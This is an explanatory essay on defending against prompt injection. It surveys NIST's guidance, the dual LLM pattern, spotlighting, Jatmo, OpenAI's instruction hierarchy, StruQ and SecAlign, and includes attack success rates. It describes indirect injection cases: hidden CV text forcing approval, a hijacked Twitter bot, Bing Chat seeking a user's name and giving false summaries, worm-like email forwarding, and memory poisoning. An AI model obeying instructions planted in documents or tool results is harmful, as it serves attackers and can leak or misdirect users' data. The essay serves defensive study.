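# Designing against prompt injection: NIST's guidance on untrusted inputs, data separation and split permissions

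## How text that a model reads can act as an instruction

Prompt injection is an attack in which text given to a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and writing assistants, overrides the instructions of the system's designer or user. Companies now connect these models to inboxes, file stores and the web, where much of the text comes from people whom neither the designer nor the user knows. If one of those people writes text that the model follows as a command, the system may serve the writer and harm its own user. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, still ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models, although Coker (2026) notes in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that incidents so far have been limited.

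The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the Department of Commerce that develops measurements, tests and technical standards. Its guidance on prompt injection sits inside a long reference work on attacks against machine learning. NIST published editions of that work in January 2024 and March 2025, and NIST (2026) announced a draft of the next on November 9, 2026. (The draft has "SI", for superintelligence, where the earlier editions had "AI". An executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to swap the terms, as Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported.)

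The 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues) describes its guidance as voluntary, so it creates no legal requirement and gives no legal defence to a company that followed it. It also doesn't recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on the use. It gives designers a vocabulary for attacks, a survey of defences with their known limits, and the advice to assume that injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted input, meaning any content that someone other than the designer or user could have written or changed.

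### One sequence of text

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. It predicts a likely next token from a sequence of tokens, adds it to the end, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Ordinary software assembles the starting sequence. The sequence usually begins with the system prompt, which holds the designer's standing instructions (for example, that the model is a financial assistant and should be brief). Then come the earlier turns of the conversation, the user's request, and any material the software has fetched. In retrieval-augmented generation, a very common design, the software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the sequence.

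By the time the model runs, all of this is one string. The designer can put tags or headings around the parts, but the tags are only more tokens, and nothing forces the model to treat the text under one heading as instructions and the text under another as data. Anyone who can write into the data can therefore put instructions there that the model may follow. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security weaknesses in language-model applications to this lack of separation between instructions and data.

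They compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, which has affected websites for decades. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a website looks up a customer's account balance by name, and the programmer built the query by pasting whatever the visitor typed into the middle of an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name changes the command itself, and the database runs the changed version. An attacker may be able to copy or alter everything in the database this way.

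Parameterised queries are a good remedy for this in databases. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the name belongs, and sends the name separately. The database then treats the name only as a value to look up and never runs it as a command. Where a placeholder can be used, this holds for every possible input. GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) illustrates the technique with the same kind of balance lookup, and notes that some parts of an SQL query cannot take a placeholder, so programmers still have to be careful there.

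Language models do not separate commands from data as databases do. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous. He had noticed that security professionals who know web applications well tend to assume the attacks are alike, which can undermine the defences they choose. He argues that a database handles commands and values differently, so engineers could enforce that difference, but a language model only ever predicts the next token. Training a model to prioritise instructions, or marking some of the text as data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. He thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never go away as SQL injection largely has, and advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk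 may be a poor use for a language model.

The two views are easier to reconcile than the word "dangerous" suggests. NIST's guidance uses SQL injection to explain what causes prompt injection, while David C objects to what people then infer about how to prevent it. Because the model has no built-in boundary, a designer has no guarantee that it will ignore a planted instruction, but David C's argument doesn't establish how often the model will follow one. Training might make that rare, and tests are needed to measure how rare.

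David C compares prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem instead of SQL injection. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that a less privileged outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is, in David C's phrase, "inherently confusable", so the sensible course is to limit the harm that the confusion can cause. The main concern is then what the system can do after it has read a hostile text.

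### Who attacks, and who is harmed

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types text that overrides the designer's instructions, perhaps to make the model disclose a system prompt that the company considers a trade secret. The harm usually falls on the company that runs the system, or on outsiders if the user wanted help with something harmful.

In indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a document. The attacker needs no account on the system and no direct contact with it, only control over something it will later fetch. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the person harmed is often the system's own user. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score each CV against the requirements of a job. One applicant has hidden text in the CV that tells the model to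 approve it, and the model follows that text instead of scoring the CV as the recruiter asked.

Jailbreaking should be distinguished from both. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get past the restrictions on what a model will produce, such as its refusal to help with a crime. Willison (2024) complained that NIST's 2024 edition wrongly treated jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts jailbreaks and direct prompt injection under a wider heading, "direct prompting attack", which covers anything hostile that the user types. Jailbreaking and prompt injection still overlap, since Vassilev and colleagues also describe attackers who inject a jailbreak through a document. The practical difference for a designer is large, though, because a jailbreaker is working against the designer, whereas in indirect injection the user and the designer want the same thing and somebody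 else wrote the hostile text.

### Agents, tools and the kinds of harm

When a model only produces text, a planted instruction might corrupt a summary, and an attentive user may notice. An agent is software that repeatedly prompts a model and carries out the actions the model chooses. Each action is a call to a tool, which is a function such as sending an email, reading a file or running code. The software gives the model a list of the tools, and the model's output names one and fills in the details, such as an address and a message. The software then makes the call, adds the result to the sequence of text, and prompts the model again.

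Tools therefore help an attacker by turning a wrong answer into a wrong action, which may be finished before anyone has looked at it. David C advises designers to assume, as the worst case, that an attacker can do anything that direct access to the same tools would allow. Tools also help an attacker by bringing in more text. Each web page or email that the agent opens goes into the same sequence as the user's request and may contain instructions. Dehghantanha (2026), in a survey of research from 2023 to 2025, finds that tools and retrieval greatly expand what an attacker can reach. Indirect prompt injection that makes an agent carry out the attacker's task is usually called agent hijacking.

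Vassilev and colleagues sort the damage from indirect injection into three kinds. A loss of availability means that legitimate users cannot use the system properly, for example because planted text makes the model do a long, pointless task before it answers. A loss of integrity means that the system serves the attacker's ends, for instance by giving a false summary of a source. A loss of privacy means that information reaches someone who should not have it. An assistant built into an email program, for example, might forward the user's messages to the attacker. One attack can cause more than one kind of damage. If a hijacked agent collects a user's files and sends them away, both integrity and privacy are lost.

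### The meeting notes

An office assistant agent, for example, might have tools for searching files, opening them and sending email. Its user asks it to find the latest meeting notes and send Bob the document he requested in them. The model chooses the search tool, and the software runs the search and adds the notes to the sequence. The model takes Bob's email address and the document's name from the notes. It then calls the tool that opens the document, writes a short covering message, and calls the email tool.

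Now suppose that a stranger has been able to edit the notes. Several things could go wrong:

- The document goes to the wrong recipient, because the stranger replaced Bob's address with another one.
- Bob receives the wrong document, possibly a confidential one, because the stranger changed the file name.
- The covering message contains something false that the stranger planted in the notes, such as a new deadline.
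- The assistant takes an extra action that nobody asked for, such as deleting a file or mailing other documents to an outside address.

The assistant takes the extra action only if the notes contain text that the model treats as an instruction. Changing the address requires no such text. An assistant that uses the false address is doing what the user asked, but it sends the user's document to the wrong person. A defence that removed every planted instruction would leave the false address in place. This case falls outside the strict definition of prompt injection because nothing has overridden the user's instructions.

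The assistant also cannot ignore the notes, because the user did not say which document Bob wanted and the answer is in the file that the stranger edited. Many useful requests depend on untrusted input in this way, so a designer cannot solve the problem by keeping all such input away from the system.

### How tests measure a defence

The most common figure in tests is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked test cases, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The choice between the two can change the result a lot. Suppose an attack on the assistant works in 5% of attempts, and the stranger can edit the notes 20 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The attack success rate would therefore be 5% if researchers count single attempts, but about 64% if they allow 20 tries at each case and count a case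 as lost when any try works.

It is also easy to get a low attack success rate by making a system useless. An assistant that never opens a file is safe from anything in the meeting notes, but it cannot send Bob his document. Tests therefore also report utility, the share of legitimate tasks that a system still completes with a defence in place. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers to measure such properties together and plot how defences compare on all of them. One defence is clearly better than another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If it stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate tasks, an organisation has to decide which matters more to it.

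The choice of attacks matters at least as much as the choice of measure. Testing a defence against a fixed collection of known attacks takes little effort and makes results easier to compare. But a real attacker who learns how the defence works will change the attack to suit. An attack designed or adjusted to beat a particular defence is called adaptive, and a defence that stops every attack in an old collection may still fail against one. Vassilev and colleagues therefore say that researchers who propose a defence should also try to break it. They add that this work is hard and slow, so evaluations are often less rigorous, and that new defences often look very strong until someone tries an attack their inventors had not foreseen.

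## 2022 to 2023: the flaw is named and a two-model design is proposed

In September 2022 the data scientist Riley Goodside posted prompts on Twitter that told GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, to translate text into French. The text contained an instruction of its own, and GPT-3 followed that instruction instead of translating the text. It did so even when Goodside added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model.

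A day later, Simon Willison, a programmer who helped create the web framework Django, named the flaw in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He had noticed that developers built products by joining a fixed instruction to whatever text a user supplied. This was the mistake behind SQL injection, and he hoped for a similar remedy, an interface that would take the instruction and the data as separate inputs. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had such an interface, and that injections still worked through the data input. By April 2023, Willison had added a note saying that the remedy looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

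Jon Cefalu found the flaw before Goodside did. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) credits him with reporting it privately to OpenAI in May 2022. His company, Preamble, dates the report to May 3 in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). According to Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI*, the company called the flaw "command injection". It kept the report private until September 22, over a week after Goodside's examples became public.

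By then people were using the attack for fun. A recruitment company had released a Twitter bot that ran on GPT-3 and replied to posts about remote work. Users hijacked it within days of Goodside's posts, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. They needed no programming skill to make it reveal its instructions and accuse a US senator of being a serial killer.

### Why Willison rejected a 99% filter

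Many people suggested using more AI to catch the attacks. A second model could reject incoming text that looked like an injection, or check the first model's answer for signs that an injection had worked. But the second model also reads the hostile text. Marco Buono wrote a passage that took over a model and led the detector to report that no injection had taken place.

One clever passage shows only that one detector was easy to beat, but Willison argues in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) and *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022) that even a very good filter would not be good enough. If a filter catches 99% of a large collection of attacks, that figure is an average across the collection. An attacker can try different wordings until one gets through, and the filter's success rate against that wording may be close to zero when he uses it against every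 customer of the same product.

Designers also have difficulty knowing how good a filter is. A programmer who forgets to use a parameterised query can correct the mistake and know that the query is now safe. When someone gets past an AI filter, the programmer can train it on the new example but cannot tell how many other attacks would also work. Willison added that a new version of the underlying model may interpret prompts differently, so testing has to start again with each upgrade. Filters also block legitimate text. A translation service that rejected anything resembling an injection could not translate Willison's articles on the subject.

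Willison (2025) disagrees with the common reply that no security measure works every time, and gives parameterised queries as a counterexample. He still holds his earlier view of filters, repeating that "in application security, 99% is a failing grade".

He did not think every application needed that standard. In 2022 he accepted that a 95% effective filter might be enough for some uses, and that it hardly mattered if a user typed something malicious and got a strange answer that only they saw. The argument is strongest where a single successful attack can do serious damage. A filter may still be worth having there because it reduces how many attacks reach the model, but it does not justify giving the model the power to delete files or send confidential documents while it reads text from strangers.

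### The attacker need not be the user

Goodside and the people who hijacked the Twitter bot typed their attacks into the system themselves. In February 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *More than you've asked for*, considered what would happen if a third party supplied the hostile text, and called this indirect prompt injection. An accidental case had already occurred when Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, looked up a user, read a critical post the user had published about it, and became hostile towards them.

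The researchers first tested a mock assistant they had built on OpenAI's text-davinci-003. It had tools for searching, opening web pages, sending email and reading an address book, but the tools returned prepared content and could not reach any real system. The expanded version of the paper, *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), added tests of a mock assistant built on the newer GPT-4 and of two commercial products. The products were Bing Chat, which also ran on GPT-4, and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type.

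The mock assistants showed what might happen once a model had tools. One read an email containing an injection and forwarded the email to people in the user's address book, so an attack could spread from one assistant to another like a computer worm. In another test, the assistant saved planted text in its long-term memory. After the researchers reset it, it behaved normally until the user asked about the earlier conversation. It then read its memory and was compromised again.

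Bing Chat produced a wider range of harms. Under one attack, it tried to get the user's real name and persuade the user to follow a link that would send the name to the attacker. Under others, it promoted a fake gift card, gave false summaries of search results, and denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. One attack gave it so much background work that it often timed out without answering. These tests covered damage to privacy, integrity and availability, the three kinds that NIST's guidance later listed. The attack on Copilot was much weaker. It could influence the suggested code in small examples but lost most of its effect in larger programs.

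Greshake and colleagues showed that the attacks were possible but did not measure how often they worked, because the outcome depended on how each conversation developed. They left that measurement to later research. They tested Bing Chat through a browser sidebar, on web pages stored on their own computer, to avoid exposing the public to the attacks. They reported that their first attempt at writing an attack often worked, even with spelling mistakes.

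In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is no longer the user, and this change mattered more than any single result. Willison's 2022 example of a harmless injection was a user who typed something malicious and got a strange answer in private. In an indirect attack, the user who gets the strange answer has done nothing wrong and may have no reason to doubt it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*, Willison (2023) called letting chatbots take in arbitrary text from untrusted sources "a huge recipe for trouble".

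It also exposed a gap in the existing filters. Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed a jailbreak, but similar text worked when it arrived inside a web page. Microsoft could presumably have filtered web pages too, but Greshake and colleagues saw a problem with either kind of filter it might use. A filter that can follow instructions might follow those in the hostile text. A simpler model without that ability might be safer from hijacking, but it could miss an instruction that the attacker had encoded and the main model could decode.

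### The dual LLM pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (April 2023), Willison assumed that nobody could yet stop a large language model (LLM) from following planted instructions, and looked for a way to build a reasonably safe assistant anyway. He began with limits on any model that reads untrusted input. It should have no tools that an attacker could abuse. If it also handles private data, it should not be able to produce links or images that point to arbitrary websites, because an image's address can contain stolen data and merely displaying the image sends that data out.

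A useful assistant can hardly work under those rules, so Willison divided the work between two models and a piece of ordinary software:

- The privileged model takes the user's request and decides which tools to call. It never reads untrusted input.
- The quarantined model reads the untrusted input and answers questions about it. It has no tools, and the designer assumes that an attacker may take control of it at any moment.
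- The controller is a conventional program with no AI in it. It runs the tools, passes text to the two models and deals with the user.

The controller stores untrusted content in a named variable and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model can use that name in a tool call, and the controller substitutes the content when it carries out the call. This lets the privileged model have a tool use the content without reading it.

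In a dual LLM design, the office assistant could deal with the request about Bob's document as follows.

| Step | What the privileged model receives | What the quarantined model receives | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The user makes the request | The request and a list of tools | Nothing | Passes on the request |
| 2. The privileged model calls the search tool | The name NOTES | Nothing | Runs the search and stores the text it finds as NOTES |
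| 3. The privileged model calls for Bob's address and the title of the document | The names ADDRESS and TITLE | The two questions and the full text of the notes | Stores the two answers as ADDRESS and TITLE |
| 4. The privileged model calls the tool that opens files | The name DOCUMENT | Nothing | Looks up the title, opens that file and stores it as DOCUMENT |
| 5. The privileged model writes a covering message and calls the email tool | Confirmation that the email has gone | Nothing | Fills in the address, attaches the document and sends the email |

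The privileged model never receives Bob's address, the title of the document or anything else in the notes, so its covering message has to be general, such as "Here is the document you asked for." If the user wants the message to mention a deadline from the notes, the quarantined model has to write that part, and the controller stores it in another variable.

Willison allowed one exception to the rule that the privileged model never receives the quarantined model's output. If the quarantined model chooses from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that its answer is on the list and then pass it to the privileged model. The assistant might need to know, for instance, whether Bob asked for one document or several. An attacker could still cause the wrong choice, but could not use the words "one" or "several" to give the privileged model a new instruction.

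### When a stranger has edited the notes

If the stranger adds an instruction to delete the user's files, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model has no tool for deleting anything. It might repeat the instruction in its answer about Bob's address, but the answer goes into a variable that the privileged model never reads. The email tool would then probably reject the answer because it isn't a valid address, so the user's request would fail but no files would be deleted. If the controller works properly, this protection doesn't depend on either model recognising the attack.

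The design gives much less protection against the false address. The stranger can replace Bob's address in the notes or plant an instruction that makes the quarantined model give a different one. Either way, the privileged model calls the email tool correctly, and the controller sends the document to the stranger. The stranger can falsify the document's title in the same two ways.

Willison did not spot this problem in 2023. Google DeepMind researchers pointed it out two years later with almost the same example, and Willison (2025) acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the flaw was new to him. As *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) puts it, an injection in this design can corrupt an answer but cannot add a request. This protection is valuable when the tools can do a lot of damage and the user's request involves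 only a few of them, but less so when the request already includes the action the attacker wants, such as sending a document by email.

### Two older ideas in security

The split follows the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user has only the permissions needed for the job. Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle in 1975, in a passage reproduced in Levchenko's *Principles* (2017). They argued mainly that it limits the damage from an accident or error, and also that it leaves fewer programs to examine when someone has misused a permission. The quarantined model can read the meeting notes without permission to send email, so it doesn't have that permission. The privileged model needs permission to send email, but it can do its job without reading the notes.

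The confused deputy problem, which David C compared to prompt injection, takes its name from Norm Hardy's 1988 *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept statistics. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging information. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The compiler held authority from both the company and the user and could not keep the two apart, so it changed a file that the user had no right to change.

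Hardy thought it hopeless to make the compiler check for forbidden file names, since there were other sensitive files and users sometimes had good reasons to write in that directory. He preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, and he did not have one.

An ordinary assistant that obeys the meeting notes is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. Willison's design stops the stranger from choosing which tools the assistant calls. But the false address is quite close to Hardy's story, because an outsider names the destination and a program with more authority sends something there. In 2025, DeepMind responded with CaMeL (partly short for "capabilities"), software that tracks where data came from and checks each action.

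### Willison's own reservations

Willison called his solution "pretty bad". He offered it as an untested theory and worried mainly that developers would find it hard to build correctly. Every new feature has to keep untrusted text away from the privileged model, and a single mistake can undo the protection. Developers often chain models, feeding the output of one into the next. An injection can travel along the chain, so text that has passed through several models is no safer than the original.

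He also expected the assistant to be less pleasant to use. One reason may be that the privileged model cannot read the meeting notes. If they say that Bob should get the document only after the finance team approves it, a human assistant would stop and check, but the privileged model will send the document unless its plan already included a question about approval. Designers can add questions with fixed answers for the cases they think of, but each one takes work, and the assistant still cannot respond to anything they did not expect.

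Asking the user to approve each email might catch a false address. Willison called human approval the best defence available at the time but did not expect it to work well. People want an assistant to save them tedious work, and if it constantly asks for permission they will learn to click "OK" without reading.

Finally, the design does not protect the user from what the quarantined model writes. If the user asks for a summary of an email, the controller displays the summary, which neither model has checked. The summary may be false, or it may be written to persuade the user to copy private data and paste it into a website that the attacker controls. An attacker can also bypass the quarantine by getting the user to paste hostile text into a request, because the privileged model trusts whatever the user types. Willison was willing to try an AI filter for this problem. It would only warn users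 about suspicious requests to copy and paste, and he thought a few unnecessary warnings would do little harm.

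## 2024: NIST's first edition, and defence by filters, markers and training

NIST published the 2024 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* nine months after Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern. In it, Vassilev and colleagues list four ways to reduce the risk from indirect prompt injection:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the kind that people prefer.
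- Filtering. Software removes instructions from the material it has retrieved before the model reads it, as Greshake and colleagues had suggested.
- A moderator. A second language model looks for signs of an attack.
- Outlier detection inside the model. A language model builds up its prediction in layers, and researchers can follow how the prediction changes from one layer to the next. An unusual path may be a sign of an unusual input.

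Vassilev and colleagues warn that a moderator could miss disinformation and other manipulation. They give no test results for any of the four suggestions, and conclude that there is "no comprehensive or foolproof solution". Future research would have to test how well the suggestions work.

All four defences try to stop the model from obeying a planted instruction, or to catch it when it does. Unlike Willison's design, none of them limits what the system can do once the model has obeyed. Elsewhere in the edition, Vassilev and colleagues mention controlled gateways to models and other conventional security measures, because there are theoretical limits on how rigorously anyone can censor a language model.

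Researchers meanwhile tried filtering untrusted text, marking it so that the model could tell it apart from other text, and training the model to ignore instructions in it. Their results are now dated because newer models have replaced the ones they tested, and adaptive attacks later broke many of the defences.

### Filtering and detection

A filter can remove the instructions from a document and pass on the rest. A classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) can instead flag the whole document so that the software withholds it.

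In *Jatmo*, Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023) explain why filtering is harder for language models than for older kinds of software. An attacker can easily evade a list of forbidden phrases, because the model understands many languages, codes and paraphrases, which the attacker can combine. Programmers also have no reliable way to tell the model that a phrase is only a quotation. In some tasks, removing everything that looks like an instruction damages the answer.

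The office assistant has one of those tasks. A filter that removed every instruction from the meeting notes would probably remove Bob's request too, leaving the assistant without the details of what to send. To keep Bob's request and remove the stranger's, the filter has to determine which one is legitimate.

The wording of a text may not show whether it is an attack. The Microsoft researchers Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, point out that a request to transfer money can be harmless when the user types it and an attack when it appears in a document. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, give an example with no attacker. They told a simulated email client, running on Microsoft's Phi-3-medium model, to summarise some emails and not to act on any requests in them.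 One email, about a team-building event, included a request to confirm receipt by reply, and the model sent the reply. That email contained little that a detector of malicious text would flag.

Checking the model's output is no easier. Software can confirm that an answer has the right format, but a false answer can pass that check. In the office assistant example, the stranger's email address is a valid address. Piet and colleagues note that checking whether an answer is correct takes a person or another capable model, and an injection might take over that model too.

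### Spotlighting: marking the untrusted text

Hines and colleagues leave the untrusted text in place but change how it looks, so that the model has a sign of where it came from. They call this spotlighting. A developer can add it to an existing product with a new system prompt and a little ordinary code. It has three forms:

- Delimiting puts a chosen symbol before and after the document. The system prompt tells the model not to obey anything between the two.
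- Datamarking puts a symbol throughout the document, for instance in place of every space, and the system prompt explains what the symbol means.
- Encoding converts the whole document into a format such as base64, a standard way to write data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The most capable models can read it without help.

Hines and colleagues tested these on 1,000 synthetic documents, each with an injection that told the model to abandon its task and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if it took over the reply completely. With no defence, 50% to 60% of the attacks succeeded when GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a widely used OpenAI model, had to summarise the documents. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference. Delimiting roughly halved the success rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero.

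The results were slightly worse when the task was to answer questions about a document. Datamarking left an attack success rate of 8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% on GPT-4, and encoding left 1.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Datamarking did no measurable harm to GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests, but encoding lowered them because the model made decoding mistakes. GPT-4 performed well on most tasks with encoded text, so Hines and colleagues recommended encoding only for the most capable models.

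They also considered what an attacker would do after learning the system prompt. They advise against delimiting, because the attacker can defeat it by writing the closing symbol into the document. For datamarking, they suggest a new random marker each time. An attacker has one chance in *N*ᵏ of guessing a marker of *k* characters drawn from a set of *N*, or one in 312.5 million for five characters from a set of 50. These odds apply only to forging the marker, and the model may still obey an instruction that has the right marker on every word.

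Hines and colleagues say they don't clearly understand why spotlighting works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), by Google researchers, later offered a partial answer. In tests on Google's Gemini model, spotlighting worked mainly by breaking up the usual tokens in the phrases that trigger an attack, and the researchers expected it to work poorly in some languages. If that is right, spotlighting may simply make the attack harder for the model to process, without doing much to help it distinguish where text came from. An attacker could then try to rewrite the attack so that the model processes it normally.

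In the office assistant, datamarking would put a symbol between the words of the meeting notes. A planted instruction to delete files would then probably succeed less often. But the symbols would not distinguish a false address from a true one, because they would show only that the address came from the notes, where the user told the assistant to look.

### Jatmo: one model for one task

Developers of language models first train a base model, which only continues text. They then teach it to follow instructions by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, here instructions paired with good responses. Piet and colleagues argue that this second stage is one of the causes of prompt injection, because it teaches the model to follow instructions wherever they appear.

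Their defence, Jatmo, skips that stage. They fine-tune a base model for a single task, such as summarising product reviews. An ordinary model carries out the task on harmless inputs to make the training examples, and the base model learns to produce the same outputs from the inputs alone. If a developer has no suitable inputs, GPT-4 can generate them. The finished model needs no prompt because it only summarises reviews. It receives only data and hasn't been trained to look for instructions there.

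Piet and colleagues tried this on seven tasks. The best attacks succeeded in 87% of cases on average against GPT-3.5 Turbo, and in less than 0.5% against the Jatmo models. Only two of 23,400 inputs with injections worked against a Jatmo model. The Jatmo models' answers were almost as good as GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

Jatmo requires a developer to train a new model for every task, so it can't be used for a chatbot, or for an office assistant whose user may ask for anything. It could still do one fixed step of the assistant's work, such as finding the title of the requested document in the notes. A Jatmo model would work well as the quarantined model in a dual LLM design because it would be much harder to divert to another task, though it would still pass on a false title if the stranger had written one.

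### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

OpenAI wanted to keep a single general model. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained one to rank instructions by source. The system prompt ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier outputs, and finally tool results such as web pages and files.

The model should still follow some low-ranked instructions. If the system prompt sets up a chatbot to sell cars and the user asks it to speak Spanish, the chatbot should do so, because the two instructions are compatible. If the user tells it to become a gardening assistant, it should carry on selling cars or refuse.

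Wallace and colleagues created training examples with compatible instructions and with conflicting ones. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and put the parts at different ranks. The model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They treated every instruction in web pages and other tool results as conflicting. To produce injections for search results, they trained another model, rewarding it for confusing the target model.

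They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version that had similar training without them. Robustness improved on all the main tests, by as much as 63% in the case of attempts to extract the system prompt. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack they had deliberately left out of training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than web browsing. This is good evidence that the model had learned something more general than a list of known attacks. Describing the same ranking in a system prompt, with no training, worked much less well.

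The trained model did about as well as the comparison model on standard tests of knowledge and language. It was more likely to refuse harmless requests on two test sets that the researchers had made difficult on purpose, one of innocent questions about the system prompt and one of innocent requests that looked like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues expected the model to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks, and left open whether any language model could become robust enough for high-stakes work as an agent.

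The meeting notes reach the office assistant as a tool's output, so they have the lowest rank. The assistant should ignore a planted instruction to delete files. But the notes also contain Bob's request, which the user has asked the assistant to act on, and it can't do that if it ignores every instruction in a tool's output. If it makes an exception for Bob, it has to work out from the text which requests the user meant, and the stranger can write one that looks like Bob's.

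This kind of training has since become normal. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), model providers deliberately train their models to prioritise higher-ranked instructions. This makes correct labels more important, because the model has learned to trust privileged text more, including hostile text that software has labelled as privileged by mistake. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extended the ranking to five levels.

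### StruQ: separate channels for instructions and data

Telephone networks once had a similar flaw. They carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, and a tone of 2,600 hertz meant that a caller had hung up. A toy whistle from a cereal box produced that tone, and people used it to make free calls. Telephone companies fixed this by separating the control signals from the voices. Hines and colleagues wanted an equivalent for language models but saw no straightforward way to build one with current designs.

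*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) approximates a separation between instructions and data. A developer supplies the two separately, and ordinary software called the front end joins them, using special tokens to mark where each begins. The front end deletes any text in the data that would produce those tokens, and repeats the search until none is left. An attacker therefore cannot forge the exact boundary between instruction and data.

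The model still has to learn from examples to respect the boundary. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, on a public collection of instructions and answers. They left at least half of the examples unchanged. In the others, they inserted a second instruction into the data and trained the model to answer only the first.

They then attacked 208 test cases with injections that told the model to print a particular word. They put each injection at the end of the data, where it is most likely to work. The table gives the share of test cases in which the attack succeeded.

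| Type of attack | Llama-7B, no defence | Llama-7B with StruQ | Mistral-7B, no defence | Mistral-7B with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most successful attack written by people | 96% | 1% | 96% | 2% |
| Another language model writes and improves the attack | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| A program searches for the best text using the model's internal calculations | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

StruQ had very little effect on the models' usefulness. Chen and colleagues measured this with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older model. Llama-7B won 67.2% of the comparisons without StruQ and 67.6% with it. Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

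The two lower rows of the table matter more than the top one. The attacks in the top row were handwritten and used the same text in every case, whereas the automated attacks in the lower rows fitted the injection to each legitimate instruction. The attack in the bottom row needs access to the model's internals, which an outsider attacking a commercial product usually lacks. But the attack in the middle row needs only another language model and repeated attempts, and it still worked in more than a third of cases against Mistral-7B. Chen and colleagues said that StruQ was not yet fully secure.

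### SecAlign: training away from the wrong answer

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argued in *SecAlign* that StruQ's training was incomplete because it showed the model the right answer to an input with an injection, but never the wrong one. A language model can produce so many different answers that making the right one more likely does little to make a particular wrong one less likely.

SecAlign uses the same separation of instruction and data but trains the model on pairs of answers, one that follows the legitimate instruction and one that obeys the injection. Researchers can assemble these pairs automatically by taking two examples from an existing collection and planting the instruction from one in the data of the other. Both answers come from the collection, which already contains a good answer to each instruction.

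The difference shows in what the two methods minimise. For an input *x* with right answer *y*, StruQ minimises −log *p*(*y* | *x*), which falls as the right answer becomes more probable. SecAlign minimises

−log σ(β(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

*r*₁ is the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the probability of the right answer, and *r*₂ is the same for the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues set the constant β at 0.1, and the function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The expression falls as *r*₁ rises or *r*₂ drops, so the training pushes the model towards the right answer and away from the wrong one. In a test on Llama-7B, the average log probability of the wrong answer was about −140 after StruQ and as low as −300 after SecAlign.

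Chen and colleagues used the same 208 test cases. The strongest automated attack succeeded in 89% of cases against an undefended Mistral-7B-Instruct, in 27% with StruQ, and in 1% with SecAlign. For Llama3-8B-Instruct the figures were 97%, 45% and 8%. Hand-written attacks succeeded in over half of cases against both undefended models, and SecAlign reduced their success rate to zero. With SecAlign, neither model lost any utility on a newer version of AlpacaEval, though StruQ had lowered the Llama model's score by about 4.5 percentage points.

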